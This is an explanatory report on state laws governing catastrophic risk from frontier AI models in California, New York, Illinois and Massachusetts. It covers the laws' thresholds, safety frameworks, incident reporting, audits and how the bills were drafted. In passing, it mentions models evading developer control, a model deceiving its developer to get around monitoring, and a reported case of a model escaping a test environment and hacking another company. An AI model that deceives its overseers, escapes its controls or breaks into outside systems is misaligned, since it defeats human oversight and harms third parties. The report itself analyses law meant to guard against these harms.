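# State Laws on Catastrophic AI Risk, and Whether Competition Between States Raises Their Standards

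## What state laws on catastrophic AI risk are and how they are made

State laws on catastrophic AI risk require developers of the most advanced AI models to explain publicly how they guard against disasters that cause dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and to report serious incidents to a state authority. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Congress had passed no comparable law by late November 2026. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes SB 1047, a California bill of February 2024, as the first at state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from the most advanced models.

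Five bills make up most of the story so far:

- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it that September.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), then in March 2026 a second bill that rewrites much of it.
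- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.
- July 2026: the Massachusetts Senate passes a stricter proposal inside an economic development bill, which was still in negotiation with the House in mid-November.

### Which models and which developers

The statutes define which AI models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, is designed for general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. New York and Illinois use the same figure. Stateline's *California, New York could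 become first states to enact laws* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A computer runs data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, however fast a computer performs them. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach it, which is why developers split the work among thousands of chips. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training that follow the first run.

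Lawmakers defined the class by a count of operations rather than by what a model can do, and a clause in SB 53 on updating the definitions suggests why. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations does reasonably well on all three, but a capability test does badly on the first because nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute (the usual shorthand for this computing work) also tracks spending, and Wiener's office, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), said that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The idea of a high compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive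 Order 14110 of 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics of SB 1047, which used the same 10^26 figure together with a training cost above $100 million, argued that the threshold might eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient training. Newsom similarly wrote in his veto message that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". SB 53 leaves this problem largely unsolved. In its opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The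 yearly review produces only recommendations, which the legislature would still have to act on. The European Union instead set a lower compute threshold and has the power to designate smaller models directly.

The second test is revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These companies have the heaviest duties, above all to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"). According to SB 53's findings, legislators wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Because the test counts revenue and not investment, a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model before it had much to sell would be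 a frontier developer with the lighter duties.

### Which harms count

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

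Under express exclusions, a developer is not responsible for information that people could already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, for lawful activity of the federal government, or for harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. If criminals used a model to defraud two million people of $1,000 each in separate schemes, the $2 billion loss would not be a catastrophe under the statute unless a court treated the schemes as one incident. But the definition concerns a risk, so a developer's duties begin before anyone is harmed.

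Legislators choose the exact figures. New York's legislature first settled on 100 deaths or serious injuries, and CSIS found thresholds of 50 to 100 casualties and $1 billion across the current state bills. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Developers must report critical safety incidents. These include, for example, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if no one is hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

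### How these bills differ from other AI laws

Very few state AI bills deal with catastrophic risk. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. About a dozen, in nine states, were about catastrophic risk. Another 320 covered deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), and 33 were broad consumer-protection bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems.

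MultiState distinguishes consumer-protection laws from SB 53 by who carries the duty. Consumer-protection laws mostly fall on deployers, such as a business that uses an AI tool to deal with its customers, while SB 53 falls on the developers who build the underlying models. This rule of thumb worked well in 2025 but has since weakened, because two newer laws can reach companies that also train frontier models. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, reports that a New York law signed the following month exposes chatbot developers to lawsuits over features unsafe for minors. The type of harm distinguishes the laws more reliably, since chatbot and employment laws protect individual children or workers, whereas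 the catastrophic-risk laws do not cover an injury to one person.

### From proposal to law

Every bill needs a legislative sponsor, the member who introduces it and carries it through the chamber. Wiener sponsored SB 53, and Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. California also recognises sponsoring groups, which are outside organisations that propose a bill, help to draft it and campaign for it. Official analyses in California list these groups as the bill's "source", and for SB 53 they were Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Sponsoring groups are not always AI safety groups. For example, a federation of labour unions sponsored California's 2026 law on automated firing and discipline, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

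After a bill is introduced, it goes to committees, which hear witnesses, propose amendments and decide whether it moves on. SB 53, introduced in January 2025, passed three Senate committees between March and May with no votes against it, and the full Senate approved it by 37 to 0 on 28 May. The senators voted before seeing most of what the law now requires, because Wiener proposed the main transparency duties in July, when the bill was already in the second chamber, the Assembly. The bill went through another round of committee hearings there. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, took the position "oppose unless amended", according to an analysis by California Assembly committee staff, and the group was still an opponent in September. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, published an estimate of about $2 million a year for eight enforcement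 staff at the state's Department of Justice.

Both chambers must pass the same text. The Assembly amended SB 53 on 5 September and passed it on 12 September, so the Senate had to vote again on the changed text before Newsom could sign it on 29 September. If neither chamber accepts the other's version, a conference committee from both chambers can work out a compromise. The Massachusetts proposal is now in a conference committee. Governor Maura Healey filed the economic development bill in spring 2026 without the AI safeguards. According to a Massachusetts Senate release (2026), a joint committee reported the bill by 18 votes to 0 in June, and the House passed a version before a Senate committee redrafted it in July. The six conference members have until 5 January 2027, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), and an NEPM reporter saw "no real sense of urgency" in mid-November.

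In California, the governor may then sign or veto the bill. If the governor does neither by the deadline, the bill becomes law.

In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate changes with the legislature, sign the original, and leave the legislature to pass the agreed changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Bores and Hochul agreed to change the RAISE Act this way, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that language from California's law replaced much of the text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, gives the dates: the legislature passed the original in June 2025, Hochul signed it on 19 December, the amendment followed on 6 January 2026, and she signed that on 27 March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers will never have to comply with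 the original version, and anyone comparing states has to check which version a source describes.

After a law is signed, an agency has to receive the reports, and someone has to bring cases. California gave the first job to its Office of Emergency Services and set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write detailed rules and enforce them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois divided the work between its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Some of the Illinois duties apply from January 2027, but the requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits apply only from January 2028. The audit requirement is the most discussed addition to the enacted laws, but no audit has yet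 been done under it.

### The question of a race to the top

In an independent audit, an outside party checks whether a developer complies with the law and its own safety framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require one every year. The Massachusetts Senate's bill would go further. It would have outside evaluators assess the dangers of the models themselves at least every 120 days, on top of a yearly compliance review, as Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Since September 2025, then, the trend appears to be toward stricter rules.

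Whether standards are rising depends partly on whether one includes 2024, and on whether one counts bills or only enacted laws. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have required third-party audits, shutdown mechanisms and risk assessments, and would have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. CSIS concludes from its comparison that the heaviest approaches have failed and the more moderate ones have become law.

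People who expect standards to keep rising often speak of a race to the top, the claim that competition or imitation between states makes their standards stricter. A race to the bottom is the opposite claim, that states weaken their standards as they compete for business. Both claims are about cause as well as direction, so testing them requires finding out whether successive state laws become stricter and whether competition between states is the reason. Laws could become stricter for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape the laws in both New York and Illinois, according to a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and the involvement of the same few companies in several states could produce similar or gradually stricter laws without any rivalry between the states. The same could happen if a new AI model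 alarmed legislators across the country at once.

These laws matter outside the states that pass them because developers offer the same models across the country. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as a de facto national standard, a rule that companies follow everywhere although no federal law requires it. Congress could still stop states from passing more such laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. States could set stricter rules under a federal floor, but not under a federal ceiling. California has already preempted local rules through SB 53, which overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

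## What the laws require, clause by clause

The three enacted laws share most of their wording. New York and Illinois took their definitions and core duties from California's SB 53, but shortened the reporting deadline, raised the penalties and added other duties. This section compares the statutory texts, using AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) for SB 53 as signed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) for the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's published text of SB 315.

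The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day developers must register, publish transparency reports and report incidents. The duty to write and follow a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028. The independent audit requirement begins on that date or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Commentators give different effective dates, and each is partly right. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a Morrison Foerster alert, gives 1 January 2027, while *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says lawmakers moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

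New York's amended RAISE Act does not require audits and takes effect on 1 January 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists an audit duty in the act and gives 1 July 2027 as its starting date. MultiState notes that earlier drafts did include audits, which may explain the mistake.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
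| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
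| State office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
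| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Federal rules that can replace state duties | For incident reporting only | For incident reporting only, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rules include audits |
| Limits on local rules | Yes | No | Yes |

### Developers and harms within the laws' reach

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. Illinois's law omits the wording about intention but covers anyone who "initiates the training" of such a model, which probably has the same effect. The $500 million revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that first passes that figure during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Illinois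 would then give it until the end of March before the audit duty applied, while California and New York give newcomers no such grace period.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The limit probably excludes few of the major models, since the law would seem to cover a chatbot that New Yorkers can use. The law also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and universities engaged in academic research on AI. California's SB 53 has neither the territorial limit nor the university exemption, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

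All three laws now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, with the same exclusions. The risk must involve mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and that harm must come about through one of the listed routes, such as a model's escape from its developer's control. Because the routes only describe how the mass harm comes about, a model that escapes its developer's control but could not plausibly cause harm on that scale poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Gluck reads the definition as also covering behaviour such as evading control in its own right, but the wording does not support that reading.

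Each statute also excludes loss of equity value from property damage, so a $100 billion fall in a developer's market value after a scandal would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters. Three of them are the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures that reduce the risk, and the review of both before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors, applies national and international standards, and makes sure that staff follow the procedures. Finally, it must explain when the developer will update the framework and how it manages risk from internal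 use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Developers must address each of these topics but choose what to write about them. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California uses the verb "approach". Gluck thinks the different verb may have no practical effect, though it could signal that New York expects more about actual operations.

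Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

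### The transparency report and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

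Releasing a model means making it available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to have them evaluate it. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report. To address that gap, the laws require large frontier developers to send the state a confidential summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, whereas New York requires its office to agree to one.

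In 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to summarise assessments made under their safety frameworks, a year before it requires them to have frameworks. In practice they will already have frameworks for California. The Illinois penalty clause also applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the clause has no separate starting date. The attorney general could argue that this covers a breach in 2027 of a framework written for California, but a developer would have a good answer, since the Illinois duty to comply with a framework only begins in 2028.

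### Incident reports

A critical safety incident can take four forms. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, and the second is loss of control of a model. These two count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts even if no one is injured.

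California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but the statute does not define that word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define the term themselves. It also reports that, early in the law's first year, the state had provided contact details for reports but had not yet released its official reporting system. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its internal investigation unfinished.

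If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer does not have to send this disclosure to the office that receives ordinary reports.

Members of the public can also report incidents. All three states exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders will learn about incidents mainly from anonymised annual summaries. These begin in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

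The injury requirement excludes many incidents. OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026 that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener, its legislative sponsor, considers this a mistake. A serious break-in at another company that injures no one and causes less than a billion dollars of damage is reportable only if the model also deceived its own developer in the way the fourth category describes.

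### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with all officers and directors except those the employee accuses.

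California's version is unusual in that it applies to foundation models of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer, and counts theft of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident. Its definition for employees is therefore wider than the one for the company's own reports. Employees can also sue, and once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

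Illinois also extended its general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The Illinois text keeps confidential the employee reports "made under Section 30", but the employee protections are in Section 20 and Section 30 has nothing to do with employees, which suggests some haste in the drafting. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

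### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor must have employed or contracted technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises or take no copies.

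The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could certify a developer that had failed to report an incident. The auditor must check whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, but doesn't have to assess whether the developer's models are safe. In the other two states, outsiders can rarely check whether a developer kept its promises, because they see only what it publishes.

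### Registration, penalties and enforcement

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's addresses, contacts and owners. Private companies must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, while public companies must list only those who own at least half. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists these statements among the duties common to all three states, but California's SB 53 contains no such requirement. Registered companies share the cost of administering the law, and a missing or false statement can cost a company $1,000 a day. Neither statute sets safety conditions for registering, as a licensing scheme would.

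The attorney general in each state can seek penalties for a missing document, an unreported incident, a breach of the developer's own framework or a materially false statement about risk or compliance. A false statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Members of the public cannot sue over these violations; California gives a private right to sue only to whistleblowers (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm.

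Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but in all three laws the penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore report a deadly loss of control, but faces no fine under these acts if it fails to do so.

New York's Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting and publication requirements through rulemaking. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to adopt regulations recognising federal reporting standards. Illinois's act has no general rulemaking clause. New York could therefore demand more information from developers without a new bill, while California and Illinois would probably need one.

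### A company's own plan or a set level of safety

All three laws rely on disclosure. The company decides how to manage catastrophic risk, but it must publish its plan and faces penalties for not following it. The laws don't set a substantive safety standard, meaning a level of safety that every model must meet whatever the company has promised. The New York legislature first passed a version of such a standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the original RAISE Act would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

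Disclosure laws prohibit broken promises, lies and unexplained retreats from earlier commitments, but they allow a weak plan that a company follows faithfully. A developer that promises to have outside biologists test every model before release breaks the law if it skips the test once to meet a launch date. Another developer that promises only to "consider appropriate evaluations" and runs a few quick ones may well have complied, although its models could be more dangerous. This gives lawyers a reason to make the next version of a company's framework vaguer. Publication partly offsets that incentive, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies' frameworks.

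A ban on unreasonable risk would reach the second developer. But someone has to decide what is unreasonable before any disaster has happened, and experts disagree about which tests would show it. A developer might not know whether a release was legal until a court ruled. A detailed list of required tests, meanwhile, could be obsolete within a year. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, John Bailey argues that AI develops too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up, so he would start with mandated transparency. His argument is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against a general standard of reasonableness, which can change as knowledge improves.

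The effect of the disclosure approach depends on what companies were already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of SB 53 as codifying practices that major companies already claim to follow. Still, a company could previously abandon a voluntary promise without legal consequence, and now it has to justify the change in public. The article overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate. SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening findings, and its operative sections contain no general duty to take care.

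Legislators could also add specific safeguards to a disclosure law without setting an overall level of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California to do this after the Hugging Face incident. The company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Every developer would then have to monitor its models, even if its framework did not include monitoring, but could still decide most other matters itself.

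### Clauses that tie one law to another

Each state allows federal rules to replace some of its own. In California and New York, the responsible office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates state law, so the state can enforce a federal document that might carry no penalties. New York also requires the developer to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. The state's other duties, including the framework and the transparency report, still apply.

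In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act, but the state can only designate a standard that requires independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, its own. A federal law that required published frameworks and prompt incident reports but not audits would not qualify. This clause governs only which federal standards Illinois accepts, so Congress could still preempt the state's law. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

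A filing made under one of the three laws does not count under the others. A developer that reports to California must still report to New York, and one registered in New York has to register again in Illinois. The shared wording reduces the work, since one published framework can meet all three sets of requirements. But the states copied the text without linking the laws. If California's legislature adopted a new definition of a frontier model after one of the yearly reviews, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until their own legislatures changed it. California's reviewers must align their recommendations with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes and must take international thresholds into account, but they have no instruction to consult other states.

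California and Illinois also limit what their cities and counties can regulate. SB 53 overrides only local rules on catastrophic risk, while Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state. The Illinois clause mentions only frontier models, so on its face a city could still regulate, for example, a simple hiring algorithm, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the clause as preempting local AI regulation generally. New York's act contains no limit on local rules.

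### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose a developer had $2 billion of revenue in 2026 and has trained a model above the threshold, which it has so far used only internally. It does some of this work in New York and Illinois. On Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights.

By then the company should have published a safety framework for California and New York, registered in New York and Illinois, and arranged to send all three states its internal-use summaries. It owes no transparency report, even after the theft, because it has not made the model available to anyone.

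The company also does not have to file an incident report with any state, because theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody has yet been hurt. This holds however dangerous the model is, unless the model helped the thief by deceiving its developer in the way the fourth category covers.

Some duties apply as soon as a model is stolen. If the company promised in its framework to notify the authorities of a theft, it must do so or face penalties in California and New York. It may not mislead the public about how it is managing catastrophic risk, for instance by announcing that its weights are secure. If it materially changes the security practices in its framework, it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. A member of its security team who reasonably believes that the stolen model poses a catastrophic danger can tell the attorney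 general of California or Illinois, with legal protection, even though the company may keep quiet.

Now suppose that at noon on Wednesday 10 March the company learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and that a patient died as a result. The theft has become a critical safety incident, and the deadlines are:

- **New York:** noon on Saturday 13 March, to the office in the Department of Financial Services.
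- **Illinois:** noon on Saturday 13 March, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **California:** 25 March, to the Office of Emergency Services, if "discovering" the incident means learning of the death. A cautious company would count from its discovery of the theft and report by 16 March.

If the attackers seem about to strike another hospital, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority by noon on Thursday 11 March. California's 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one, which leaves some doubt about whether the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so it is safer to make both.

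If the criminals had instead stolen $300 million from a bank and hurt nobody, the company would not owe any of the three states a report, because there would be no injury and the loss would be below $1 billion. If all these events had taken place in 2026, only California's law would have applied.

A company that reported the hospital death to none of the three states would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in each for a first violation. The maximum total of $3 million is 0.15 percent of its annual revenue. The first Illinois audit might not cover the episode, because Illinois does not require companies to follow a safety framework until 2028 and the auditor does not review incident reporting.

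## Who writes the bills: legislators, advocacy groups and companies

A state senator, three advocacy groups, a panel of academics, legislative staff, the governor's office and industry lobbyists influenced the text of California's SB 53. California's official bill analyses record much of this influence, because they name the outside groups behind a bill and print letters from supporters and opponents. Outside groups have a less formal role in New York and Illinois, which makes it harder to tell who drafted what there.

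### What legislative sponsors do

A bill's sponsor chooses its subject, when to introduce it and which changes to accept. Wiener's work on AI began with an intent bill, a placeholder that announces a subject before any detailed text exists, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. SB 1047 followed, and after Newsom vetoed it, Wiener tried again with SB 53.

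Wiener's first version of SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to it. By July 2025, when California Assembly staff analyzed the bill, Wiener had proposed transparency duties and several trade groups opposed it. He called the new text "a working draft" and invited feedback, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. In late August he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry while trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). Encode, one of the sponsoring groups, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments (CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

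In New York, Bores and Gounardes had to bargain with the governor while the bill awaited her signature. In Illinois, where Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the bill, the main dispute was over the audit requirement, which stayed in the bill.

Legislators may also have electoral reasons to take up AI. Wiener, Bores, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Doug Fiefia of Utah all worked on AI bills in their state legislatures and ran for another office in 2026. Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, made AI regulation a centrepiece of his campaign. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) describes him as part of a loose network of former tech employees who became state lawmakers.

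### What sponsoring groups supply

California's documents call the legislator the "author" of a bill and the outside group its "sponsor". SB 1047 had three sponsoring groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Two of them returned for SB 53, with Secure AI Project in place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Their known work in California includes the following:

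- **Center for AI Safety Action Fund.** This is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as KQED explains. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued publicly for SB 1047.
- **Encode.** This youth-led advocacy group sponsored both bills. Calvin later moved there and worked on SB 53, so the second bill had some of the first one's expertise even though his former employer was no longer a sponsor.
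- **Economic Security California Action.** It also sponsored both bills. Its director, Teri Olle, presented SB 1047 as a way to hold large technology companies accountable, and the group valued CalCompute as a check on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own most of the infrastructure.
- **Secure AI Project.** It wrote to legislators on behalf of a coalition, matching the main parts of SB 53 to recommendations from the expert panel that Newsom had set up after his veto.

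Secure AI Project's letter shows how a sponsoring group can help win support for a bill. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence, so the group could tell legislators that SB 53 followed the advice he had asked for. Groups also provide witnesses. At an Assembly hearing, Wiener introduced Adam Billen of Encode and Olle to speak for the bill, according to a CalMatters transcript.

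Another contribution is allies. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed nearly 50 supporters of SB 53, including the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation, the Service Employees International Union and the University of California. Many of these organisations do not specialise in catastrophic risk. CalCompute probably helped attract some of them, since the bill reserved three of the 14 seats on its planning consortium for labour representatives and favoured housing CalCompute at the University of California. Legislators who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe may still care what the unions in their districts think.

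It is less clear what these four groups contributed to the laws in New York and Illinois. The shared wording does not show what they contributed, because New York adopted much of California's language after SB 53 had become law, when anyone could copy it. Legislative staff also compare states' bills themselves. For example, the California Assembly committee staff who analysed SB 53 listed how its reporting deadlines and penalties differed from the RAISE Act's. Still, a group that has worked on one state's bill can explain to legislators elsewhere why each clause is there, which they could not learn from the text alone.

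### Why small groups can matter

A few outside specialists can have considerable influence because legislatures have so few of their own. One staff member, John Bennett, is credited with the Assembly committee's 29-page analysis of SB 53, which covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, deceptive models, whistleblower law and public computing. The analysis misstates the threshold in SB 1047 as 10^26 operations "per second", when the threshold was a total number of operations. The mistake had no legal effect, but it suggests that technical knowledge is scarce in the legislature.

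Staff also had very little time. The committee heard SB 53 six days after Wiener's final amendments and a day before the Assembly voted. Bennett warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate's analysis reprinted a letter in which Secure AI Project praised letting the attorney general redefine which developers the bill covered, a power the amendments had removed. With so little time, legislators have to rely on people who already know the bill.

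Only about 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in California state legislation, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). This estimate is rough, because Moses takes it from another writer, Nikola Jurkovic, and names only two active groups, Encode and the nonprofit Fathom. It excludes people who work mainly on other issues, such as child safety, and union lobbyists who support AI safety bills alongside many others.

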